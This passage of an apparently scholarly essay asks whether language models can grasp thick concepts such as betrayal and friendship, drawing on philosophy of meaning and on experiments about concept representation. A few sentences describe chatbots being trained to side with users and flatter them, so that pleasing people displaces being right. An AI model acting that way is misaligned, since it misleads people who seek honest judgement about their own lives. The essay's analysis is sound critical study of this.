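Even if thick concepts are shapeless, people who don't share the concern behind them may still be able to apply them. Bernard Williams, who thought McDowell's argument was sound, considered an anthropologist among people whose values she rejects. Suppose she wants to apply their word "chaste". In Williams's view, she must "grasp imaginatively" what they see in it, but she needn't value chastity herself. Similarly, a novelist with no religious belief can write a devout character who calls the right things blasphemous.

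McDowell accepts something similar in a footnote to *Virtue and Reason*, where he writes that a person can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without being inside it, if it has enough affinity with her own. The second premise should therefore say that extending a thick concept to new cases takes either the concern or a good imaginative grasp of it. Hare thought an outsider needed even less and could just observe how new cases resemble old ones. McDowell's followers reply that the relevant resemblances are evaluative.

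A language model doesn't quite match either outsider. It has no upbringing or values of its own to imagine from, at least in any sense that everyone accepts. Yet it is much better placed than an outsider who has only neutral descriptions, because its training text is full of evaluations. When people write about a betrayal, they also call it shabby, forgive it, or ask what they did to deserve it. The model can learn how "betrayal" is connected with these words and reactions. Even if the similarities are evaluative, many of them are there in the text.

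The premise that a model shares no human concern is harder to test, because "concern" can mean several things. If it means feeling or wanting, nobody has settled whether models have it, and most arguments about friendship with machines depend on that question. If it means a stable tendency to give some considerations more weight than others, language models do have one, but it may differ from ours. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models from most major providers a survey based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to a few basic values such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models relied on different foundations from a nationally representative human sample and from one another, and these differences grew as the models became more capable.

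Loyalty may be one case where the difference matters. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked systems to describe and rank their own ethical ideas, and found that they favoured the "individualizing" foundations, which in this theory are care and fairness. Loyalty belongs to the other group. A chatbot with that profile might give too little weight to what Lena owed Maya after twenty years, or to what Maya still owes Lena. But both studies concern what models write when asked about values in general, and a person can rank loyalty low on a questionnaire and still recognise a betrayal immediately.

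### What success or failure on new cases would show

Language models classify many new cases as people do, but fail on others. If a model matched competent human users even on unfamiliar cases of loyalty and betrayal, it would refute the conclusion of the argument from shared concern. At least one step of the argument would then have to be wrong, but we wouldn't know which. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that the model had found a neutral pattern. McDowell could reply that it had learned from the evaluations in its training text, depending on people who do share the concern. Williams's readers might see a working substitute for imaginative grasp.

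To test shapelessness itself, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on neutral descriptions, with every evaluative word removed, and label each act only by whether competent speakers call it tactful. If the model then sorted new acts well, the neutral descriptions must have contained a usable pattern. Ordinary language models can't provide this evidence, and neither can Delphi, which was trained on evaluative judgements. Failure would prove little, since the model might just have needed more examples.

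An ordinary chatbot's mistakes are also hard to interpret, because the chatbot may not know that Lena was ill, or its training may have rewarded it for siding with the user. Mistakes would support McDowell only in cases where judging by factual resemblance gives a different answer from judging by the point of the word. For example, two friends might both keep a secret from Maya, using nearly the same words, when one is planning her birthday party and the other is hiding an affair with Maya's partner. A model that follows surface resemblance will treat them alike. Pairs like this, with only the morally important detail changed, would be a better test than a large number of ordinary cases.

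They also show why consistency is hard to measure. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) includes a measure of whether a model applies ethical principles consistently across contexts instead of shifting under situational pressure. That is a reasonable thing to want, since a chatbot shouldn't change its verdict on Lena because Maya sounds angry. But anyone who scores consistency has to decide which changes of context should change the answer, and if McDowell is right, they can't decide that by following a rule.

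McDowell also wrote about hard cases, in which people run out of arguments and can only say "But don't you see?" He thought there could still be something to see, but he warned that selfish fantasy distorts our vision and recommended humility. Models may go wrong in another way, by being too definite. The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2024) found that large models come close to people's overall preferences but express them in an exaggerated, almost deterministic form, while people's answers are more graded. A model can therefore agree with the majority and still fail to reflect how divided people are.

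### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes *reckoning* from *judgement*. Reckoning is what he thinks current systems do, and it covers calculation of every kind, including the pattern-finding of learned models. Judgement, in his sense, is dispassionate thought that suits the situation and is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. This takes more than deciding a case that no rule settles, so a perfect score on new cases would not much impress him.

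Smith bases this on the fact that machines, in his view, have no stake in the difference between the world and their picture of it. He takes from the philosopher John Haugeland the idea that computers don't give a damn. When Tom says that Lena behaved badly, he is talking about a woman who exists whatever he thinks of her. He knows he could be wrong about her, and he would mind. Smith's argument doesn't depend on machines following rules. He thinks learned models improve on hand-written systems because they don't assume that the world is already divided into neat objects and categories.

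Aristotle similarly distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness. A clever person is good at reaching whatever goal he has, which makes him more dangerous if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom also includes having good goals.

It is hard to say what difference the commitment missing from Smith's reckoning systems makes to a verdict. Perhaps a system without it will fail to notice when its categories don't fit, or won't check a story that sounds wrong. But researchers can test for such failures, and developers can train models to avoid them, so a reckoning system might one day pass every test that a committed human judge would pass. If commitment makes no difference to the verdicts, someone who only wants to know whether "betrayal" is the right word has no reason to prefer a judge who has it. A radiologist who stopped caring about her patients years ago may still read scans as accurately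 as ever, even though her patients have lost something.

Smith can answer that no set of tests covers everything that might happen. Someone who cares about getting it right has a reason to keep checking when nobody is testing her, which makes her more trustworthy in situations nobody foresaw. This answer has some force, because the counting argument showed how little a finite record guarantees. But it makes his distinction a prediction about reliability, and that prediction might be false. Caring can also make judgement worse. Tom, for example, may be unfair to Lena because he cares about Maya.

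Smith's argument about responsibility is stronger. If Tom persuades Maya that Lena betrayed her and he is wrong, he can apologise to both women and try to repair the damage, and they can hold it against him if he doesn't. This accountability bears on whether he should have been the one to give the verdict, though it doesn't make the verdict more likely to be correct.

Aristotle also described an ability that stops short of practical wisdom, *synesis*, which translators render as "understanding" or "good sense". He said it consists in judging well when somebody else talks about a practical matter, without issuing commands about what to do, as practical wisdom does. A chatbot that could reliably tell Maya whether Lena's behaviour was a betrayal would match the part of *synesis* that involves getting such verdicts right, but Maya would still have to decide whether to ring Lena.

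## Whether a system that learns from text can mean anything by "friend"

In an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, ants crossing a beach happen to leave a trail that spells "Lena was never your friend". Maya might be shaken when she reads it, but the ants haven't told her anything. If Tom texts her the same words, he makes a claim about Lena, which may be false. A sceptic could say that a chatbot's words mean no more than the ants' trail, even if it classified every quarrel as competent people would.

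### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with rules for handling Chinese characters, a language he doesn't know. People outside pass in questions, and he uses the rules to match the shapes and copy out answers that a native speaker would accept. If a question asks whether Iago was Othello's friend, he can return a sensible answer without knowing that it concerns friendship. He argued that a computer does only what he does in the room, and concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* entry gives the central claim as "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics", which means that rules for handling symbols don't give those symbols meaning.

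The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and leave the room, and would still not understand a word. His answer is less conclusive than it sounds, because a part that understands nothing can belong to a whole that understands. Maya understands English, for example, although none of her neurons does.

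In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. A learner who looks up the word for "friend" finds more unknown shapes, and looking those up only leads to others. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is whatever connects a word to the things or experiences it is about, beyond its links to other words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that Harnad was concerned with meaning, whereas Searle was concerned with understanding, and that Harnad thought his problem could be solved. He proposed tying some of the symbols to perception.

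Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

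This works for a while because A and B mostly exchange small talk. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks B to try it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends back "Cool idea, great job!", a reply B used to give to similar messages. A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail at this point.

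Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, chiefly what speakers use the words to communicate.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives words and nothing else.
3. No learner can work out that relation from words alone, however many it receives.
4. Therefore such a system cannot learn what words mean.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. People produced the text that models train on while dealing with one another and with the world, so the premise is less obvious for that text than for a dictionary. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare learning from such text to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement. The octopus thought experiment is a weak guide to how far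 a learner can work back from text to its causes.

Bender and Koller say that a model trained on computer code alone couldn't learn what programs do, but they concede that published code often includes tests listing inputs and expected outputs. They add that a learner could use these tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. Ordinary prose contains something similar to these tests. A novel may report that a woman said she was fine and then didn't ring her sister for a month, which is evidence about what "fine" can be used to convey.

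The bear example also now gives the argument little support. When Bender and Koller gave the plea for help to the 2019 model GPT-2, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that later models give plausible answers to such requests. Bender and Koller could object that these models were trained on survival guides, while the octopus had only small talk. But they also wrote that the amount of text was irrelevant to their point.

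Researchers disagree about whether a model trained only on text can understand language. In a 2022 survey described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that it could, in a non-trivial sense.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill reject the first premise. "Justice" and "wit" are meaningful, though nobody can point to what they refer to. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like, since a country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps bigger than a house. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. In this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery. A change in one concept carries over to the rest. Once credit cards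 existed, everyone could see that people would be able to buy stamps with them.

"Friend" fits this account well because it is connected with trust, confiding, letting someone down and forgiving them. When families began to stream funerals online, people didn't need a new definition of "friend" to discuss whether a friend who watched from abroad had been there for the bereaved. According to Piantadosi and Hill, a model that tracks such connections has some of the meaning of "friend", though they don't claim it has all of it. Reference is part of the role of some concepts, and they think acting in an environment like ours might give machines a richer understanding.

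The best objection is that the same pattern of relations can fit more than one subject. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) uses the word "and" as an example. "A and B" is true only if A is true and B is true. An electrical circuit whose lamp lights only if two switches are on can have the same pattern, but it doesn't mean "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English. So the weights alone can't determine whether the model's "friend" means friend.

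The objection seems right that structure alone isn't enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree, because matching structures are trivially easy to find, although they say words like "and" may be an exception. But the imagined community doesn't exist, and real models learn from text written by people who had friends. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the right patterns of words could ground a model's output if they were also "caused in the right way". A defender of conceptual roles can therefore answer the objection by including the history of the words as well as their structure. That history is the subject of the next reply.

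### Borrowed reference

Most people, including Putnam by his own account, can't tell an elm from a beech. Yet if Maya points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam explained this by saying that speakers like her rely on people who can tell the trees apart. In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts that he was mistaken. He couldn't have been mistaken if his word "arthritis" had meant whatever he took it to mean. In both cases, the speaker's community partly determines what the word means.

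*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this to chatbots. In its example, Luke has heard only one claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he proved arithmetic incomplete, which is false because Kurt Gödel did. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. A language model also gets its words from people who were using them to refer to things. This challenges the second premise of the octopus argument, because the history of the words in the model's input can determine what they refer to, even if the model has no access to that history.

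Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that it can't. They cite Saul Kripke, who helped develop this theory of reference and wrote that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark has not borrowed the reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model has no such intentions.

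One of their reasons is weak. They write that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but this is true only of the initial encoding, before context changes it. Their main objection still stands, because a system could separate the two uses without intending anything. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention required can't be demanding, because small children borrow words without thinking about communities or reference. Whether a model can have even this modest kind of intention is an open question.

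Another response is to deny that meaning requires intention. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that meaning is grounded outside the speaker's mind. They suggest that a system's word can refer to whatever was the main cause of the information it received with that word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a chatbot reporting the credit score of someone named Muhammad might then be referring to a famous boxer. This is a problem for names that many people share, but less of one for "friend", since friends are plausibly the main cause of what people write about friends.

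Borrowing also works differently for "friend" than for "elm", because a botanist can settle which tree is an elm, but no expert can settle whether a true friend would tell Maya about her partner's affair. The community agrees on enough of the word's meaning to make calling Iago a friend a mistake, but disputes the rest. The community may also borrow from models. *Technohybridism* (2026) asks how a community's use of words changes once it starts reading what models write. If enough people discuss their friends with chatbots, the chatbots may influence what "friend" means.

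Even if this reply succeeds, it helps Maya very little. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, but Maya hopes that a system advising her about Lena knows more than that about friendship.

### Training as a tie to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what could connect a network's vectors, the numbers inside it, to the world. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. Four of them are links to perception, to other words, to a database or to a conversation partner's understanding, and these only connect one representation to another. The fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it is about, and only this solves the problem.

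They draw two conditions for it from theories of how brain states represent things. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, a history of learning or selection must have given the state a function it can fail to perform. Smoke has no such function, so it can't misrepresent anything, but some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, and if one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

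A language model plausibly meets the first condition indirectly. Its text comes from people who dealt with the world, and most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also connect to it only through what others have said. The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word is a task within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that post-training meets it. When raters reward answers for being true, the model acquires the task of getting facts right, and a false answer is a failure at that task.

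Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Perhaps the most serious difficulty is deciding what job training gives the model. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about frogs, which snap at both flies and small dark pellets: is the job of the frog's eye to detect flies, or small dark things? Raters reward answers that they believe or like, and these often differ from true ones. The difference hardly matters for "Paris is the capital of France", which raters can check, but they cannot check whether Lena betrayed Maya, and collections of human ratings favour flattering replies. For friendship, then, the model's job may be closer to pleasing people than to being right about their friends, which makes the appeal to training weakest on the questions Maya needs answered.

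When the final version of their paper appeared, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that models now more often process images and use tools. They had argued in the original paper that images aren't enough to solve the problem. CLIP, an early model that learned to match photographs with captions, ties words to images, but nothing in its training gave it the function of representing the world correctly. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly observes that a model trained on images has only indirect access to the world.

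Action helps only if its results feed back into training. In a system called SayCan, a language model split requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never changed the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room in 2020. The agent looked at unfamiliar objects, received their names, such as "dax", and was then rewarded for picking up the one named. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's words referred to objects in that room.

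### What is different about friendship

A photograph of two people laughing might show friends, cousins or actors. Friendship has no look or smell, so a system that has never seen or touched anything is at less of a disadvantage with "friend" than with "coconut". (How much a lack of sensory experience shows in a model's concepts is a matter for experiments.)

People also conduct much of a friendship in words. If Lena writes "I'm sorry, I couldn't face it", that message is the apology, whereas a text about a coconut contains no coconut. Letters, chats and forum posts contain real promises, confidences and quarrels as well as descriptions of them. The octopus argument depends on a sharp line between words and what they are about, and that line is much less sharp for a concept like friendship. Bender and Koller themselves thought the octopus could manage the islanders' small talk, because the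 purpose of that talk was mainly social.

This advantage has limits. Iago speaks to Othello as a friend would, but his words are false because he wishes Othello harm. Writers often explain such motives, especially in novels, but a model that has only two people's messages has to infer them. Words can also commit the speaker. If Tom tells Maya "I'm your friend", she can hold him to it later. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) counts taking part in a practice of giving reasons and being held to account as one kind of grounding, and argues that models rely on the grounding people have already done instead of achieving their own.

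The way people learn the concept is another reason to doubt that a model can mean anything by "friend". Bender and Koller cite evidence that children don't learn language just by hearing it. Toddlers pick up a new word from an adult who is attending to the same thing as they are, but not from a speaker hidden behind a screen. Children also learn about friendship by taking part in it. A girl who tells a secret and hears it repeated the next day learns something about trust by making a mistake and being hurt by it. Training corrects a model's predictions about other people's friendships, but the model doesn't lose a friend when it predicts wrongly.

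### A reader who never had a friend

Suppose Nora grew up in a remote house with a dutiful guardian and an excellent library. She has read thousands of novels, letters and memoirs, but has never had a friend. She can explain why Iago wasn't Othello's friend, and why a friend's absence from a funeral hurts more than a colleague's. If she said that Iago was his friend, she would be making a mistake about friendship. That is good evidence that she means the same thing by "friend" as Maya does, and that a person can learn the meaning without having had a friend.

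Nora would still learn something if she made a friend at forty. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room, and who seems to learn something when she first sees red. Nora might likewise learn what it is like to be missed. She might also get better at practical things, such as telling whether a silence means anger or embarrassment. But she wouldn't say she had been using the wrong word all those years. She lacked part of a full understanding of friendship, and someone who thinks understanding comes in degrees can say she already had a good deal of it.

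Nora draws on more than books when she reads. She has been lonely, has wanted someone's approval and has depended on her guardian, so when a novel describes a betrayal she can build on feelings she has had. Her case shows that a reader can mean something by "friend" without having experienced friendship, but not that a reader could do so without any experience at all, so the same conclusion may not hold for a language model.

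Mandelkern and Linzen describe someone closer to a model. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a screen that shows text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to use it, and they expect most people to agree that his words refer to things outside. But one of his messages is "Get me out of here!", which suggests that he has wants. If he lacked those too, intuitions about whether his words refer to anything would be much less reliable, because nobody has met a fluent writer who wanted nothing.

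There is therefore a fairly good case that a chatbot's word "friend" refers to friends. It rests on the word's history and its connections with other words, and a model could have both without wanting anything. The case that the chatbot understands friendship as Nora does is weaker, because she draws on experiences that nobody has shown it to have.

Maya can learn something from the chatbot's answer in either case. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that chatbots' sentences are strictly meaningless, but they accept that people can gain knowledge by reading them as if a competent speaker had written them. On their view, the chatbot has told Maya no more about Lena than the ants did. Unlike the ants' trail, though, its answer may still be worth reading if such answers are usually right.

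## Experiments on how models represent and use abstract concepts

Nora can bring her own loneliness to a novel about friendship. If a language model has no comparable experience, the lack might show in what it associates with a word. Psychologists study these associations in people by asking them to list whatever a word brings to mind, a method called property generation.

### Listing what comes to mind

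*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated two such studies on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first study had collected people's lists for 296 abstract German nouns. The researchers gave the models English translations of 293 of these nouns and asked each model, usually ten times, for four things that came to mind "as spontaneously as possible". The instructions included "hug, friends, joy, sun" as a sample answer for "sympathy".

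Each item then went into one of four categories: things the senses can detect, such as a hug; social items, such as friends; inner states, such as joy; and verbal associations, such as the sun, which goes with sympathy without describing it. The models listed many more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer emotions and other inner states.

Averages like these can hide mistakes. A model that mentioned other people for "logic" but not for "sympathy" might still list the right number of social items overall. So for each category, the researchers compared the human and model shares noun by noun, using Pearson's r. If xᵢ is the human share for noun i and yᵢ is the model's, then

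r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 if the two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Averaged over the four categories, the best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, while two panels of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. Squared, these correlations mean that the best model accounts for about 14% of the variation in people's numbers, and a second panel would account for about 94%. The models agreed with one another much more than with people, even though they came from competing companies.

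The second study used a guessing game in which a player gives five short clues to a word and a partner tries to name it from those clues alone. It used a different set of categories and 236 abstract words, many of them for emotions. The best model scored 0.36 in the full results (0.33 in the main text), compared with 0.91 for people.

The gap is probably real, but these figures may exaggerate it. The human figure compares one panel with another, whereas ten answers from one model are more like ten answers from one person, and nobody would expect one person's answers to match a panel's at 0.97. Sorting the items also takes judgement. The two human coders in the guessing study agreed only 64% of the time, and different coders sorted the human lists and the models' lists. Chlapanis and colleagues used Gemini models to sort the models' answers. When they sorted three models' lists by hand instead,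 the average r for the first study hardly changed, so the automatic sorting doesn't explain the gap. A cleaner test would use the same coder for the human lists and the models' lists.

They also conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. Their results for concrete words don't quite support this. The models did better with concrete words than with abstract ones, but they still produced odd lists and scored between 0.29 and 0.53, while people scored above 0.9.

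### Asking about emotion directly

The models did much better when the researchers named the dimension they cared about. In a third experiment, the models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 statements, such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The other statements covered dimensions such as colour, sound, morality and time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation (r) of 0.76.

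It is unclear how close this is to human agreement, because the paper gives the human figure as 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix. The appendix also gives figures for single dimensions, which range from 0.62 to 0.91. With one dimension at 0.62, the average could reach 0.89 only if the other 13 were all at 0.91, so 0.78 looks more likely. If 0.78 is correct, the best models rate these words about as well as can be measured with these data.

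| | Listing (abstract words) | Guessing game (abstract words) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| People | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.78 or 0.89 |

Results from the two Gemma models suggest that listing is a poor measure of how well a model understands a concept. The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of weights. The larger one is far better at rating words but worse at both listing tasks. It's hard to believe that the smaller model understands abstract concepts better than the larger one, or that Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, understands them better than GPT-5.4, but both would be true if listing measured understanding.

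People's lists also vary for reasons unrelated to understanding. Asked about "divorce", a family lawyer might list petition, custody, settlement and court, while someone whose marriage has just ended might list shouting, relief, insomnia and an empty flat. The lawyer's list leaves out feelings, but that doesn't mean she doesn't understand divorce. In the guessing game, the models' scores depended only on whether their clues had the same mix of categories as people's, not on whether the clues helped the partner, so a model could give excellent clues and still score badly.

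So the low scores are better evidence of how models tend to answer than of what they understand. Those tendencies still matter when someone asks for advice. Maya won't ask her chatbot to rate "absence" for emotion, and she needs it to consider shame or grief without being asked. But four words about a noun are weak evidence of how a model would reply to a long message about a funeral, in which the user has already brought up feelings.

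The ratings also bear on whether a system needs senses to learn concepts. Chlapanis and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Nature Human Behaviour*, who found that models agreed well with human ratings on dimensions that don't involve the senses or movement, and less well on those that do. In the newer results, the largest models have mostly caught up on the senses. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.89 on sensory dimensions, while Gemma 3 4B was slightly below zero. Movement is still a weakness, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at only 0.12. Even the small models did fairly well on emotional and social dimensions, where size made little difference. These results fit the earlier suggestion that lacking a body is less of a disadvantage for learning "friend" than for learning "coconut".

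### Features for inner states and social life

A model that can rate the emotional content of a word must have some information about it. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for that information inside two small Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, a form of the dictionary learning that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that approximates a layer's activations x as a sum,

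x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, or feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the f's at zero, so it describes each step of the model's processing with a few features.

To find promising features, the researchers collected sentences that ended in a known noun, removed the noun, and recorded which features were active just before the model would have supplied it. For example, one sentence described friends who seem to have forgotten your birthday and then jump out of the dark, and the missing noun was "surprise". The researchers kept features that responded to at least five nouns of the same kind. They then gave the model listing prompts for the 751 rated nouns and compared each feature's activity with the human ratings.

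For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with human judgements at an r between 0.6 and 0.8, though picking the best of many candidates inflates this figure somewhat. Even so, while the model was preparing to list properties, some of its features matched human judgements of emotion or sociability much better than its lists did. The model had information about these dimensions, but little of it appeared in the lists.

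To test whether such features affect the output, Chlapanis and colleagues fixed single features at a high value, as in the Golden Gate Bridge test, and repeated the listing task. Turning up the social feature increased social items by 14.7%, and turning up the inner-state feature increased items about inner states by 9.4%. The sensory feature had a smaller effect, at 5.3%. However, these features do not match human categories exactly. One that tracked social ratings seemed to be mostly about family and kinship, and one that tracked sensory ratings was about food.

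Steering a model towards feelings by holding a feature at a high value makes it mention feelings in every list, whereas people mention them for only some words. The model's lists therefore still differ from people's, and the researchers don't claim otherwise.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the "afraid" pattern responded to the Tylenol doses although nobody had asked about emotion. A model that lists few emotion words when asked for a concept's properties, answering "sun" for "sympathy" for example, may therefore still use information about emotion unprompted to choose a tone or a warning.

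### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Unlike listing, the tasks in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) have clear wrong answers. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, acknowledged that it didn't.

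The researchers first explain that exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few questions can rule out every misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get all her haikus wrong in the same way.

The paper's formal definition starts with X, the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f gives each string a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't, and f* is the correct interpretation. H is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set S of strings from X such that any f in H that matches f* on S also matches it on all of X. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it matches f* on the keystone but not on all of X. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like prosperous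 places.

This answers part of the puzzle about finite examples. We trust a person after a few correct verdicts because we assume she won't judge the remaining cases in some bizarre way that also fits those verdicts. We need separate evidence to assume the same of a model.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as "slant rhyme", "zero-sum game" and "sunk cost fallacy". They treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models gave one 94.2% of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the researchers then set three kinds of task:

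- In classification, the model decided whether an example fitted the concept. The potemkin rate was 0.55.
- In generation, it produced an example under constraints. One possible combination was a piece about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity". The rate was 0.40.
- In editing, it changed an example so that it did or didn't fit. The rate was again 0.40.

The classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 0.55 means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. The researchers doubled the share so that guessing yes or no at random, which gets half the answers wrong, would score 1. For the other two tasks, the rate is the share of wrong answers.

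The part of the test closest to Maya's question used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists judged whether each post showed a bias such as catastrophising, or assuming that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. The models' classification rates were between 0.62 and 0.82, which means that 31% to 41% of their answers differed from the majority judgement of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1 got 41% of the biases wrong, but only 9% of the game theory examples, where the answer can be calculated.

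Some of those differences may not be mistakes. The framework allows only one correct interpretation of each concept, which is reasonable for a haiku, less so for a bias in someone's account of a quarrel, and would be wrong for a contested concept like "true friend". A majority of the three psychologists may also be only two, and the third may have agreed with the model.

Mancoridis and colleagues address two other objections. One is that a definition alone is too weak a keystone, since a student can recite a formula without knowing how to use it. They answer this well by rerunning the analysis with stricter keystones, which also required several correct classifications, and finding that performance on further examples improved only modestly.

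The other objection is that people might fail the tasks too. The study's answer to this is weaker, because it gives examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make but doesn't report how people did on the same tasks. Some tasks were hard. One asked for a game with a 3×3 table of payoffs and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse), sometimes with no payoff repeated. Many people who understand Pareto optimality would get this wrong. The study shows that models which define a concept well often misapply it, but without a human comparison it can't show that they do so much more often than people.

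The researchers also tested models' consistency by having each one produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it in a separate conversation whether the result fitted the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 had done no better than GPT-4o when editing examples, so a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

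In a last test, models wrote new questions on concepts from a standard exam, answered them and graded the answers. The grades conflicted with the answers about 31% of the time on average, which Mancoridis and colleagues double to get a rate of 0.62. They call this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But a conflict could come from an arithmetic error rather than a misunderstood concept, so the figure may also be too high.

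All seven models in the main test date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The error rates should therefore not be read as those of current chatbots. The argument about keystones is less dated because it doesn't depend on how often a particular model fails. A chatbot's training text contains so many definitions of betrayal that giving a fluent one is weak evidence that the chatbot will recognise a betrayal.

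### Which words belong together

Definitions and examples test one concept at a time, but researchers can also test whether a model arranges many concepts as people do, as with the map of 159 relationships. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did this for 77 openly available models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 familiar things, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car. An algorithm then used each model's answers to place the things in a space, with those rated similar close together.

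The human map came from about 12,000 people, who had picked the odd one out of three objects. The researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's map to fit it as closely as possible, then calculated

R² = 1 − (squared distance remaining) / (total spread of the human map).

A perfect match would score 1. The best model scored 0.49.

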